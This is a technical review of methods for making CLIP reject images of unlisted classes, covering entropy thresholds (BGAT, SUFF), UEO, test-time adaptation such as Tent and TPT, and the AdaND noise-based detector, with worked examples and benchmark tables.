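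But this kind of leakage cannot be the whole explanation. OSLoPrompt's generated names for PACS are all animals, instruments and buildings, yet its scores imply that it rejected about 97% of the people after training on one image per class. An unknown prompt trained on images such as wolves and mandolins did transfer to a very different class, but this transfer was easy because it went from images close to the known classes to images far from them.

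The figures are much lower on VLCS, which has the same unknown class. ODG-CLIP's scores imply that it rejected about 79% of the people, and SeeCLIP's imply about 82%. The VLCS pictures are ordinary photographs, in which a person may well stand next to a car or sit on a chair, which are both known classes. A generator that draws one subject per picture would rarely produce such scenes.

Results also get worse as the class list grows. These are H-scores on PACS, Mini-DomainNet and the full DomainNet:

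| Collection | Known classes | Unknown classes | Frozen CLIP | ODG-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 6 | 1 | 76.77% | 99.70% |
| Mini-DomainNet | 90 | 36 | 68.94% | 94.48% |
| DomainNet | 300 | 45 | 45.79% | 68.97% |

ODG-CLIP leads frozen CLIP by 23 points on DomainNet, a more informative result than its near-perfect score on PACS. On "quickdraw", which consists of hasty line drawings, it labels 25.41% of known images correctly and has an H-score of 25.47%, so it accepts about three in four unknown drawings as known. Its training domains included sketches, clip art and paintings, but nothing as crude as these drawings.

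None of the three papers reports separate results for near and far unknowns, even though OSLoPrompt and SeeCLIP were designed for near ones. The published H-scores cover whole collections, so they cannot show whether the perturbed images help with near unknowns. A test of this would resemble ImageNet-X, with sibling classes split between the known and unknown sets.

All three methods also assume that the generator can draw something like the unknown classes that will appear. In these benchmarks, the unknown classes are everyday things that are common in the pretraining data of both CLIP and Stable Diffusion. A hospital's unknown class might be a disease that nobody had photographed when the generator was trained, as was the case for COVID-19 pneumonia in 2019. GPT-4o couldn't have named such a disease, and Stable Diffusion couldn't have drawn it. The unknown prompt might still reject it if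 training had produced a general boundary around the known conditions, but the model might instead classify it as ordinary pneumonia. N C and colleagues acknowledge a milder form of the problem. They expect useful stand-ins to be hard to generate when the known classes differ only subtly, and they warn that very specific requests can leave unrelated artefacts in the images.

A model could also learn such artefacts as signs of the unknown, because every training image labelled "unknown" is generated and every known one is real. The prompt may therefore partly detect the texture of generated pictures, which real unknown images lack. The high rejection rates on real images of unlisted classes show that it learns more than that. A simple, direct test would be to generate pictures of the known classes with the same software and count how many the model rejects. ODG-CLIP, OSLoPrompt and SeeCLIP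 all use Stable Diffusion, but their main results don't include this test.

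## Rejecting images by entropy: the Office-Home experiments

An entropy threshold on frozen CLIP rejects images whose probabilities are spread too evenly over the listed classes. Unlike training an unknown prompt, it needs no labelled images or image generator. On ImageNet, entropy ranked images about as well as the softmax score. But entropy can be low for a clear picture of an unlisted class and high for a poor picture of a listed one.

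Take the class list "computer, mug, chair", a temperature of 0.01, and two images with invented cosines:

| Image | computer | mug | chair | Top probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sketch of a mug (known) | 0.215 | 0.225 | 0.210 | 62.9% ("mug") | 0.91 |
| photograph of a keyboard (unknown) | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 99.9% ("computer") | 0.01 |

The maximum entropy for three classes is 1.10. A threshold at half of that, 0.55, rejects the mug and accepts the keyboard as a computer. A threshold above 0.91 accepts both images, and one below 0.01 rejects both. Because the known image has the higher entropy, no threshold gets both right, so the H-score for this pair is always 0. MCM and the maximum cosine don't help, since both rank the keyboard as more "known" than the mug.

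A similar limit applies to whole collections. Let $a$ be the share of known images that a threshold accepts and $b$ the share of unknown images that it rejects. Whenever the threshold accepts a known image and rejects an unknown one, the two are in the right order, so $ab$ can't exceed the AUROC. A harmonic mean is never larger than the corresponding geometric mean, which gives

$$H \le \sqrt{ab} \le \sqrt{\text{AUROC}}.$$

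An AUROC of 75% therefore caps the H-score at about 87%, whatever the threshold. Real systems usually fall short of the cap, partly because they mislabel some of the images they accept. *Realistic Unsupervised CLIP Fine-tuning with Universal Entropy Optimization* (Liang, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) compared several methods on four image domains and found that the best H-score over all thresholds rose roughly linearly with the AUROC. It also found that, on clip art, each method's H-score changed notably with the threshold, by amounts that differed between methods.

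### Unknown classes that collect under one known name

The keyboard example comes from *Beyond Retraining* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), which ran frozen CLIP on the four domains of Office-Home. It listed 25 of the dataset's 65 classes and treated the other 40 as unknown. The list included "computer" but not "keyboard", and CLIP classified nearly all the keyboard images as "computer". The experiments with prompt tuning listed 54 classes, so their H-scores are not comparable with the ones here.

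Li and colleagues call this pull semantic affinity anchoring. They count an unknown class as anchored if at least half of its images get the same known name. With CLIP, 53% of the unknown classes in Office-Home were anchored, from 40% in art to 65% in product pictures. The share averaged 51% over eleven test sets and was highest for satellite images (80%) and pet breeds (76%). On Office-Home, it was no lower for two other models of the same type, SigLIP (67%) and ALIGN (54%).

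These figures probably overstate how much anchoring harms an entropy threshold, because they are based only on the predicted labels, not on the model's confidence. If the model labels 60% of shelf images "chair", each with a probability of 30%, the class is anchored, but its images still have high entropy and are easy to reject. Anchoring is also more likely when the images are spread over fewer names, and the satellite test has only five known classes.

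When Li and colleagues plotted CLIP's H-score against the threshold for each domain of Office-Home, the best threshold differed between domains, even though the domains shared the same class list.

### Setting the threshold from the scores themselves

Li and colleagues' VLM-OpenXpert keeps CLIP frozen. Its two parts are SUFF, which alters the image vectors, and BGAT, which chooses the threshold. Qin and colleagues tried BGAT as a filter for training images.

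BGAT needs the whole unlabelled collection at once. It computes the entropy $S$ of every image and then transforms it, because most known images have entropies close to 0 and the scores are very lopsided. The Box-Cox transformation is

$$S^{(\lambda)}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{S^{\lambda}-1}{\lambda} & \lambda\neq 0\\[4pt] \log S & \lambda=0,\end{cases}$$

with $\lambda$ chosen to make the transformed scores look as much like a bell curve as possible. BGAT then fits a mixture of two bell curves, one for known and one for unknown images, and places the threshold midway between their centres. Finally it converts the threshold back to the original scale.

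Suppose $\lambda$ is 0, which makes the transformation logarithmic, and the two curves centre on entropies of 0.05 and 0.80. The midpoint on the logarithmic scale corresponds to an entropy of $\sqrt{0.05\times0.80}=0.20$. Without the transformation, the midpoint would be 0.425, and many more unknown images would pass as known. The transformation mattered most for SigLIP, whose known images have especially lopsided scores. It raised SigLIP's average H-score over Office-Home and one other collection from 79.9% to 86.5%, but CLIP's only from 82.1% to 82.7%.

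In theory the midpoint is not the best place for the cut. If known and unknown images are equally common and both kinds of mistake cost the same, the fewest mistakes occur where the two curves cross. But the position of the crossing depends heavily on the width of the curves, and the fit tends to underestimate the width of the known one. The midpoint uses only the centres, which the fit estimates more reliably. These are the H-scores of frozen CLIP-B/16 with five rules, averaged over the four domains of Office-Home:

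| Threshold rule | Original image vectors | Vectors altered by SUFF |
|---|---|---|
| Half the maximum entropy | 55.3% | 80.8% |
| Mean entropy of all images | 75.6% | 80.4% |
| Split into two tight groups (k-means) | 73.5% | 81.1% |
| Crossing of two bell curves | 57.2% | 61.6% |
| BGAT | 78.3% | 81.2% |

With the original vectors, BGAT is 23 points better than the fixed rule, whose worst result is 46.4%, on product pictures. The fixed rule's threshold, half the maximum entropy, is probably far too lenient for such pictures. With 25 names that threshold is about 1.6, and many unknown images have entropies below it.

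BGAT's advantage is less impressive against a threshold set at the mean entropy, which requires no fitting. Over eleven test sets, BGAT led by 1.45 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 2.93. Four of those sets are the domains of Office-Home, which share their classes, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than eleven independent tests would give.

The Box-Cox transformation is an increasing function, so it doesn't change which of two images has the higher entropy, and neither does any other part of BGAT. BGAT would therefore still rate the keyboard as more "known" than the sketched mug.

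### Removing an "unknown" subspace

SUFF is meant to change the order. It uses BGAT's threshold $T$ and the centres of the two curves, $\mu_{\text{known}}$ and $\mu_{\text{unk}}$, to pick out two groups of images. Those with entropy at or below $(\mu_{\text{known}}+T)/2$ count as confidently known, and those above $(\mu_{\text{unk}}+T)/2$ as confidently unknown. For each group it computes a singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which the image vectors vary most, and keeps enough of them to cover 80% of the variation. The directions kept for the first group span a "known" subspace, and those kept for the second span an "unknown" subspace.

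SUFF then projects every image vector $x$ onto both subspaces and subtracts part of the unknown projection:

$$x^{*}=x-\alpha\,P_{\text{unk}}x,\qquad \alpha=\frac{e^{s_{\text{unk}}}}{e^{s_{\text{known}}}+e^{s_{\text{unk}}}},$$

where $s_{\text{unk}}$ is the cosine between $x$ and its projection $P_{\text{unk}}x$, and $s_{\text{known}}$ the same for the known subspace. The system recomputes the entropies from the altered vectors and runs BGAT again. Images below the new threshold keep the label that CLIP gave them originally, so SUFF cannot turn a correct label into a wrong one.

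The weight $\alpha$ always lies between 0.27 and 0.73, because the cosine between a vector and its own projection lies between 0 and 1. With cosines of 0.9 and 0.8, $\alpha$ is 0.52. Every image, known or unknown, therefore loses roughly half of its component in the unknown subspace, so $\alpha$ does little to separate the two kinds. (The pseudocode in the same paper instead computes $\alpha$ as the length of the projection divided by the length of the image vector, which would usually remove more.) If SUFF does separate them, the main reason must be that the unknown subspace contributes more to an unknown image's match with a class name than to a known image's.

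In the example, suppose that most of the keyboard's resemblance to "computer" lies there. If subtracting it changed the keyboard's three cosines to 0.205, 0.200 and 0.195 and left the mug's unchanged, the keyboard's entropy would rise from 0.01 to 1.02, while the mug's would stay at 0.91. A threshold of 0.95 would then reject the keyboard and accept the mug, which no threshold could do with the original vectors.

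However, SUFF selects unknown images by their high entropy, and the keyboard has almost none. SUFF would put it in the confidently known group, and might put the sketched mug in the confidently unknown group. Anchored images can benefit only if the features that tie them to the known class also appear in unknown images that the model classifies less confidently. Li and colleagues attribute the anchoring that remains after filtering to this initial selection, which may miss the features of some unknown images. They don't discuss the opposite risk, that hard known images shape the unknown subspace.

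With CLIP, the filter reduced the share of anchored classes in Office-Home from 53% to 24%, but the share in the satellite images stayed at 80%. Plots for Office-Home show the entropy of the unknown images rising towards the maximum while that of the known images stays where it was.

The paper reports only H-scores, not the AUROC before and after filtering that would directly measure the change in ranking. The best substitute is the gain that remains under a good threshold. With BGAT setting the threshold before and after filtering, SUFF added 2.9 points on Office-Home for CLIP, 2.1 for ALIGN and less than one for SigLIP. Across the eleven test sets, the gain with CLIP was 2.8 points, with a confidence interval from 1.3 to 4.3. Some of this gain may still come from images that were already ranked correctly but fell on the wrong side of BGAT's threshold. The much larger gain under the fixed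 rule, 25 points on Office-Home, comes mostly from correcting a bad threshold.

### Beside methods that retrain

Most earlier methods for this task train on the unlabelled test images and push doubtful ones away from the known classes. Li and colleagues object that this distorts CLIP's representation when an unknown class really does resemble a known one, as a keyboard resembles a computer. Their comparison gives these H-scores on Office-Home and on VisDA-2017, a collection with six known and six unknown classes:

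| Method | Image encoder | What it trains on | Office-Home | VisDA-2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLC | ViT-B/16 | labelled images of another domain, then test images | 71.5% | 83.4% |
| COCA | ViT-B/16 | labelled images of another domain, then test images | 79.8% | 86.3% |
| UniOT | ViT-B/16 | labelled images of another domain and test images | 80.3% | – |
| UEO | ViT-B/16 | test images only | 75.6% | 82.6% |
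| VLM-OpenXpert | ViT-B/16 | nothing | 81.2% | 89.0% |
| UOTA | ViT-B/32 | test images only | 80.4% | 85.3% |
| VLM-OpenXpert | ViT-B/32 | nothing | 80.0% | 87.6% |

VLM-OpenXpert matches the best retrained methods on Office-Home and beats them by two to three points on VisDA-2017. It took 20 seconds to process 4,375 everyday photographs from Office-Home, nearly all of it to compute the image vectors, while UEO took 347 seconds. Its lead over UEO depends on the threshold used for UEO. In a separate test on Office-Home, UEO scored 67.0% on its own, 75.9% with BGAT's threshold, and 78.8% with both BGAT's threshold and SUFF. The scores with BGAT match those in the main comparison in three of the four domains, so the main comparison seems to have already used BGAT's threshold for UEO.

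Frozen CLIP with BGAT scored 78.3%, more than UEO with BGAT. If both used the same encoder, as the paper's defaults imply, UEO's training lowered the score by about two points.

VLM-OpenXpert helps little where CLIP barely recognises the known classes. On DomainNet, which has 100 known and 245 unknown classes in six domains, the method with the large ViT-L/14 encoder scored 87.3% on photographs and 82.9% on clip art, against 79.2% and 75.4% for MCM with the mean score as its threshold. On quickdraw's line drawings, it scored 39.4% against MCM's 38.4%. The gains on satellite images and textures were below one point. Filtering and a better threshold can recover information that CLIP's vectors contain, but the vectors may contain little useful information when the images' appearance has changed greatly.

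Li and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the class list and asked it to name the main object or reply "unknown". GPT-4o scored 89.2% on everyday photographs with the 25 class names of Office-Home, almost the same as VLM-OpenXpert with the large encoder (89.5%). It scored 55.0% on clip art with the 100 class names of DomainNet, where VLM-OpenXpert scored 83.2%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may handle long lists better.

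### Universal entropy optimisation

Liang and colleagues proposed universal entropy optimisation (UEO), which uses entropy both to train the model and to evaluate it. UEO tunes CLIP on unlabelled images when the user doesn't know whether the class list fits them. Some listed classes may be absent from the images, and some images may show unlisted classes.

Lowering the entropy of every training image would make CLIP more decisive, but it would do the same for the unknown ones. The ideal would be to lower the entropy of known images and raise that of unknown ones. Nobody has told the system which is which, so UEO uses CLIP's own confidence as a guide. Let $w(x)$ be the largest softmax probability for image $x$, and let $p(x)$ be its probabilities over the list. The loss for a batch is

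$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_x \tilde w(x)\,H\big(p(x)\big)-H(\bar p),\qquad \bar p=\sum_x \tilde v(x)\,p(x).$$

The weights $\tilde w$ are proportional to $w$, the weights $\tilde v$ are proportional to $1/w$, and each set adds up to one. The sum lowers the entropy of individual images, mainly confident ones. The other term raises the entropy of an average prediction in which unconfident images have the most weight.

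UEO averages the predictions before raising their entropy in order to protect hard known images. A batch may contain no unknown images, and then raising the entropy of each unconfident image would make the model less sure of known ones. An average can have high entropy even if its parts do not. If the model is certain that one image is a mug and another is a chair, each prediction has an entropy of 0, but their equal mixture has an entropy of 0.69. However, the model could also satisfy this term by confidently labeling one unknown image of a keyboard "computer" and another "chair", so the term doesn't force any single unknown image to have high entropy.

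CLIP's mistakes also affect the weights. In a batch of just the two example images, the keyboard gets 61% of the weight in the term that lowers entropy, and the mug gets 61% in the average whose entropy the training raises, so UEO trains the model in the wrong direction for this pair.

Training changes the four prompt vectors, as in CoOp, and the scaling and shift values in the normalisation layers of the image encoder. Liang and colleagues tested it on 15 domains from four collections, including Office-Home, with a ResNet-50 version of CLIP and a separate test set that always contained both known and unknown classes. Each cell gives the accuracy on known classes, then the AUROC:

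| Method | Training images show only listed classes | Training images also show unlisted classes |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen CLIP | 64.9% / 74.0% | 64.9% / 74.0% |
| Plain entropy minimisation | 65.1% / 74.2% | 65.0% / 73.9% |
| UEO's loss with equal weights | 69.5% / 74.1% | 69.4% / 72.7% |
| UPL (trains on CLIP's most confident labels) | 67.9% / 74.9% | 68.0% / 74.8% |
| UEO | 69.1% / 75.1% | 69.2% / 74.4% |

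UEO improves accuracy by about four points and leaves the ranking of known and unknown images almost unchanged. The weights in its loss help mainly when the training images include unlisted classes. In that case, InfoMax, which uses the same loss with equal weights, has a lower AUROC than frozen CLIP, while UEO's is slightly higher. UPL ranks images at least as well as UEO there but gains less accuracy.

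Some losses are not visible in the averages. On VisDA-2017, when some listed classes were missing from the training images and some unlisted ones were present, tuning only the prompt cut the AUROC from 81.6% to 74.7%. Tuning the normalisation layers as well gave 81.2%. Prompt tuning with UEO can therefore worsen the ranking, as tuning on labelled images does on iWildCam.

Liang and colleagues also tried a version that was told which training images belonged to unknown classes. When they gave more weight to the term that raises entropy, this version detected unknown classes better, but its accuracy on known classes dropped sharply. Raising entropy on unknown images therefore seems to reduce accuracy on known ones even when the system never confuses the two, so the way UEO weights images can't be the whole problem. Liang and colleagues warn that in sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis,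 UEO may detect unknown classes worse than the original CLIP.

On Office-Home alone, with the same mismatch between list and images, UEO raised accuracy from 73.2% to 76.5% and AUROC from 75.0% to 75.6%, so the fall in H-score under BGAT is surprising. The different encoders or test procedures could explain it, or training may have made the entropies harder to threshold while preserving their order. Measuring AUROC in the newer experiments would show whether the order was preserved.

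### When unknown images are rare

The theory behind BGAT assumes that known and unknown images are about equally common. Let the two groups have bell-shaped scores with centres $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and the same spread $\sigma$, and let $\pi$ be the share of unknown images. The threshold with the fewest mistakes is then

$$T=\frac{\mu_1+\mu_2}{2}+\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu_2-\mu_1}\,\log\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

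The last term is 0 when half the images are unknown, and the midpoint is best. The rarer the unknown images, the higher the threshold should be. Suppose the centres are 0 and 2 and the spread is 1. The midpoint then accepts 84% of known images and rejects 84% of unknown ones, for an H-score of 84% whatever the mix. In a collection of 1,000 images, the rejections look like this:

| Unknown images | Known images rejected | Unknown images rejected | Share of rejections that are right |
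|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 79 | 421 | 84% |
| 50 | 151 | 42 | 22% |
| 10 | 157 | 8 | 5% |

With 50 unknown images, the formula moves the threshold from 1, the midpoint, to 2.47, and the total number of mistakes falls from 159 to about 40. The higher threshold wrongly rejects about 6 known images instead of 151, but it correctly rejects only 16 of the 50 unknown images instead of 42. Someone who must catch unknown images may therefore still prefer the midpoint. The H-score is always higher at the midpoint here, because it gives known and unknown images equal weight.

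If only a few images are unknown, the two curves may also fit best when both cover known images, one the easy images and the other the hard ones. The midpoint would then separate, for example, clear photographs of mugs from sketches of mugs. The same could happen in a collection with no unknown images, because BGAT always fits two groups.

Li and colleagues did vary the number of unknown classes in Office-Home, testing 25, 30, 40, 50 and 60 of its 65. In every setting, VLM-OpenXpert beat UEO and SHOT, an older method that retrains the model. But even the smallest setting makes 38% of the classes unknown, far more than most users would expect.

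A study from December 2025 looked at the rarer cases. Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025), in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, used SUN397, a collection of scenes, with indoor places as the known classes and outdoor ones as unknown. They also changed the mix of subtypes within each known class, for example more bakeries and fewer banquet halls among the places to shop and eat. Among their baselines was an entropy score from a classifier trained on labelled indoor scenes, without CLIP's class-name prompts. They ran it with about 5% and about 50% of the images unknown:

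| Unknown scenes | AUROC, 5% unknown | AUROC, 50% unknown | AUPRC, 5% unknown | AUPRC, 50% unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water, ice, snow | 58% | 52% | 8% | 58% |
| Mountains, desert, sky | 58% | 63% | 7% | 45% |
| Forest, field, jungle | 56% | 62% | 10% | 67% |

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, here shows how many of the images that a system flags as unknown really are unknown, averaged over thresholds. (In the group with mountains, the true share of unknown images was probably well below 50%, because the softmax score's AUPRC of 28% is lower than any ranking can produce at an even split.)

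The AUPRC falls sharply when unknown images are rare, but the AUROC shows no consistent trend, so entropy ranks the images about as well as when unknown images are common. A random ranking has an AUPRC equal to the share of unknown images, which is about 5% when they are rare and 50% when they are common. Each rejection is less likely to be right when unknown images are rare, as in the table of 1,000 images.

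When unknown images are rare, methods that learn from the unlabelled images also have few examples of them to learn from. A common approach trains a detector to tell the old labelled images from the new unlabelled ones, in the hope that it will pick out the new classes. If few of the new images belong to unknown classes, the detector can do well at this task by learning how the known classes have changed. Chaudhari and colleagues prove for a simplified linear model that such a detector can rank unknown images worse than chance.

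The paper's own method, CoLOR, trains detectors that flag different shares of the new images, from 2% to 45%, while trying not to flag the old ones. It keeps the detector that flags the most new images while flagging at most 1% of the old ones. It doesn't need to know in advance how common unknown images are. CoLOR had a clear lead when unknown images made up less than a fifth of the new images, and the other methods caught up once that share passed about 30%. All the baselines failed when the share was below 1%.

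A stronger encoder raised the scores but did not remove the problem. With CLIP ViT-L/14 image vectors and about 7% unknown images, two trained methods, PULSE and the old-against-new detector, had the same AUROC of 96% but AUPRCs of 60% and 87%, respectively. The same AUROC can therefore go with very different numbers of false alarms. CoLOR reached an AUROC of 99% and an AUPRC of 95%. ZOC, a zero-shot method that uses a smaller CLIP and generates its own candidate names, had an AUROC of 82% and an AUPRC of 23%.

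CoLOR's guarantee assumes that every kind of known image in the new collection also appears, even if rarely, among the old labelled ones. A change in the proportions of bakeries and banquet halls meets that condition, but Office-Home's change from photographs to clip art does not. If the labelled images include no drawings, the detector may flag a drawing of a known object, such as a mug, as readily as an unknown object, such as a keyboard.

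## Adapting to a test stream by minimising entropy

Test-time adaptation updates a model during use, on each batch of unlabelled images as it arrives. BGAT, by contrast, needs the whole unlabelled collection before it can set a threshold, and UEO finishes training before the model is used. Test-time adaptation usually tries to make predictions on the incoming images more confident, which helps when only their appearance has changed. If the stream also contains unknown classes, the updates can make the model confident about those too, so that a confidence threshold no longer rejects them.

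### How Tent works

The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) traces entropy minimisation at test time to Tent, a method from 2021. For each batch, Tent computes the entropy of the predictions and takes a gradient step to lower it. With CLIP, the step changes only the scaling and shift values in the normalisation layers of the image encoder.

The rationale for minimising entropy is that many changes in appearance lower a model's confidence without changing its predicted class (*WISE-ATTA*, 2026). A model may still classify a blurred dog as "dog", but with 60% confidence instead of 95%, and minimising entropy moves the confidence back towards 95%. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) compared three methods on CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of CIFAR-10 with no unknown classes. Tent had the largest average benefit, especially on the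 noisiest images, but did slight harm on a few mild corruptions where the model was already accurate. Even without unknown classes, entropy minimisation can fail if the change in appearance has merged images of different classes into one cluster, because adaptation then reinforces the wrong grouping (*Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, 2026).

Lafon, Vargas Hakim and colleagues (2025), in *CLIPTTA*, worked out the direction of Tent's step. In terms of the cosines $s_k$, their result amounts to

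$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial s_k}=-\frac{p_k}{\tau}\,\big(\log p_k+H\big).$$

The entropy $H$ is the probability-weighted average of $-\log p_k$, so $\log p_k + H$ is never negative for the most probable class. Lowering the entropy therefore raises the cosine with the predicted name, even when the prediction is wrong, as it always is for an image of an unknown class.

The formula also gives the strength of the push towards the predicted name. These are the values for the invented dog and person from the discussion of prompt tuning, with the list "dog, cat, horse" and a temperature of 0.01:

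| Image | Top probability | Push towards the predicted name |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 95.0% ("dog") | 14.8 |
| dog, after its gaps have doubled | 99.8% ("dog") | 1.5 |
| person | 66.5% ("horse") | 28.3 |

The push from minimising entropy is zero when all class names are equally likely and when one name has all the probability. It is strongest in between, where unknown images that slightly resemble a listed class often fall. Once the model is confident about the known images, they contribute little, and a few unknown images can dominate the updates.

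### Updating on known, filtered or all images

Cao and colleagues measured the damage on 44 combinations of datasets, pairing each of eleven sets of known images with four sets of unknown ones. Half the images in each stream were unknown. Every method used CLIP-B/16, a confidence score computed at CLIP's temperature of 0.01, and the adaptive threshold described earlier. Besides Tent, they tested SoTTA and test-time prompt tuning (TPT). SoTTA keeps confident images in a memory and updates on the most confident of them every 64 steps. TPT tunes the prompt separately for each image.

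Averaged over the eleven known sets, the H-score was 66.3% for frozen CLIP, 61.3% for Tent, 66.9% for SoTTA and 65.7% for TPT. Tent was worse than frozen CLIP on eight of the eleven and better by less than a point on the other three.

To find the cause, Cao and colleagues ran each method with three choices of images for the updates. One run used only images that truly belonged to known classes, which is impossible in practice because it requires the answers. Another used the images that passed the threshold, as a real system would, and the last used all of them. These are the averages with CIFAR-10 as the known images. Each cell gives the accuracy on known images, the share of unknown images rejected, and the H-score, in percent:

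| Method | Only known images | Images that pass the threshold | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 90.28 / 88.81 / 89.34 | 88.69 / 70.19 / 77.78 | 84.76 / 59.91 / 69.41 |
| SoTTA | 89.87 / 89.92 / 89.71 | 89.73 / 84.47 / 86.88 | 89.52 / 82.23 / 85.50 |
| TPT | 85.45 / 91.52 / 88.20 | 80.90 / 91.52 / 85.72 | 84.38 / 79.40 / 80.92 |

Frozen CLIP scored 82.64 / 91.07 / 86.47. With the filter, Tent's accuracy on known images was six points higher, but its rejection rate for unknown images was 21 points lower. A better threshold could recover only part of this loss, because Tent also ranked the images less well. Over five random orders of the stream, its AUROC averaged 86.7%, compared with 94.6% for frozen CLIP.

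Tent did the most harm when the unknown images were the ones that frozen CLIP rejects most easily. With house numbers in the stream, it cut the rejection rate from 98.4% to 52.9%. With textures, the rate fell only from 91.8% to 88.5%, and the H-score rose by 2.4 points. House numbers look much alike, so an update that pulls one towards a known class may pull the others too, though Cao and colleagues did not test this.

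They measured the size of the gradients in the last normalisation layer of the image encoder, using house numbers as the unknown images. An unknown image often produced a gradient about ten times as large as a known one. At first, the filter caught nearly all the unknown images, but the few it missed had a strong effect on the model. The scores of other unknown images then rose, so more of them passed the filter and produced more large gradients. By the end, the model was confident about the unknown images too. Their gradients shrank, as the formula predicts, but by then their scores were hardly different from those of known images.

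SoTTA suffers less because it updates only on the most confident images, few of which are unknown. OSTTA discards images whose confidence drops during adaptation, according to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026). That filter fails if adaptation raises the confidence of unknown images, as it did for most of them in Cao and colleagues' test of Tent. Lafon and colleagues' results suggest that it fails with CLIP. On CIFAR-10 with house numbers, OSTTA had an AUROC of 60.5%, compared with 98.5% for frozen CLIP.

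The damage also depends on how common unknown images are. These are H-scores on CIFAR-10:

| Share of unknown images | Frozen CLIP | Tent | SoTTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 86.39% | 88.66% | 89.26% |
| 50% | 86.47% | 77.78% | 86.88% |
| 75% | 86.42% | 42.93% | 73.56% |

Tent was still ahead of frozen CLIP when a quarter of the images were unknown, which is a larger proportion than many users would expect. On ImageNet, however, it was slightly behind at that proportion (63.4% against 63.7%). Updating after every image makes the results more extreme. With these updates, Tent correctly labelled 91.8% of the images in a CIFAR-10 stream without unknown classes, compared with 78.0% for frozen CLIP with a threshold. When half the images were unknown, it rejected only 7.5% of the unknown ones.

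### Tuning the prompt for one image at a time

TPT avoids this build-up by restoring the original prompt before each new image. For each image, it makes 64 randomly cropped and flipped copies, called views, and keeps those with the most confident predictions, typically a tenth. It then averages their predictions and takes a gradient step on the prompt vectors to lower the entropy of the average.

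With the filter, TPT rejected about as many unknown CIFAR-10 test images as frozen CLIP (91.52% against 91.07%), but accuracy on known images fell from 82.64% to 80.90%. Prompt tuning on labelled images tends instead to accept too many unknown ones. The adaptive threshold may explain the difference. Tuning raises the scores of images that pass the filter, so a threshold placed between the high and low scores would also rise and reject more borderline known images. When TPT tuned on every image, accuracy on known images was 84.38% but rejection of unknown ones fell to 79.40%, which is consistent with higher confidence on both known and unknown images.

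*What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* (Sukumar and Thayasiyam, November 2026) examined each step of this recipe. On ImageNet-A, choosing views by entropy accounted for 18.94 points of accuracy and averaging them for 2.13. The gradient step changed accuracy by −0.03 points, which is indistinguishable from no update. This is partly because the selection keeps the most confident views, and a fully confident view contributes nothing to the gradient, as the table of pushes shows.

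They then found that low entropy identified correctly classified views fairly well over all test images, with an AUROC of 0.788 for a vision transformer and 0.738 for a convolutional encoder. But choosing better views can only help when the averaged prediction is wrong and at least one view is right, which was true of 49% to 73% of errors. On those images the AUROC was 0.503 and 0.501, no better than chance.

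This result could have been an artefact, because the averaged prediction that defines the errors comes from the same views used to measure the ranking. Sukumar and Thayasiyam tested this by splitting the 64 views at random, using one half to find the errors and the other to measure the ranking. The result hardly changed. On these difficult images, accuracy was 17.17% when views were chosen at random, 20.15% when chosen by entropy, and 84.03% when chosen with knowledge of the right label. Choosing by entropy achieved less than a twentieth of the possible gain over random choice.

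Entropy doesn't account for crop size, so a crop of background covering only 8% of an image can get a confident prediction. Sukumar and Thayasiyam ranked views by a mixture of entropy and crop area, which is known when the crop is made. This beat entropy alone on 14 of 15 datasets, although they tuned two settings for the mixture and none for the entropy rule.

The audit covers methods that work on views of one image, not Tent, and measures only classification accuracy. The choice of views could also harm rejection. Given a photograph of a keyboard and a list of categories that includes "computer", these methods would tend to keep the crops that look most like a computer.

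### A separate detector beside a frozen model

Cao and colleagues' own method, AdaND (Adaptive Noise Detector), leaves CLIP unchanged and trains a separate detector, a single linear layer that accepts or rejects each image based on CLIP's image vector. CLIP still supplies the class label, so updates to the detector can't damage the classifier.

The detector uses frozen CLIP's accept-or-reject decisions as training labels and updates after every 128 images. For the first ten updates, the system keeps using frozen CLIP's decisions. After that, it uses the detector's score with an adaptive threshold. The detector can outperform the decisions it learns from, presumably because a single linear layer fits their general pattern and not their scattered mistakes.

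Like BGAT, the adaptive threshold always finds two groups, so it rejects many known images in a stream without unknown classes. AdaND therefore inserts an image of random Gaussian noise after every eight real ones and labels it unknown. The noise images enter both the detector's training and the calculation of the threshold, so the low-scoring group always has some members that belong there. These are the results with ImageNet as the known images:

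| Version | Accuracy, no unknown images in the stream | H-score, half the images unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen CLIP | 47.68% | 64.77% |
| Frozen CLIP with inserted noise | 50.07% | 64.95% |
| Detector without inserted noise | 37.54% | 73.00% |
| AdaND (detector with inserted noise) | 63.96% | 73.09% |

Lafon and colleagues measured frozen CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet at 66.7% without rejection. On a stream containing only images from known categories, accuracy with rejection was below that figure by about 19 points for frozen CLIP, about 29 for the detector without noise, and about three for AdaND.

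AdaND also had the highest H-score on the ImageNet variants:

| Known images | Frozen CLIP | Tent | SoTTA | TPT | AdaND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 64.77% | 57.66% | 59.47% | 64.25% | 73.09% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 59.92% | 59.25% | 59.06% | 59.37% | 67.72% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 47.01% | 43.11% | 46.60% | 45.50% | 53.77% |
| ImageNet-R | 71.81% | 72.30% | 72.99% | 71.40% | 80.25% |
| ImageNet-A | 47.53% | 47.60% | 49.04% | 47.02% | 56.41% |

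AdaND leads frozen CLIP by seven to nine points throughout. But the unknown images again come from the same four collections each time, so the detector may partly learn to tell collections apart, as may the methods that move NegLabel's vectors.

A test with near unknowns from NINCO supports that suspicion. Frozen CLIP rejected 71.9% of them and AdaND only 55.7%. Without inserted noise, the detector rejected 78.0%, but its H-score was only 1.2 points above frozen CLIP's. Random noise looks so unlike any photograph that the threshold may settle between the noise and the photographs, so the near unknowns are accepted.

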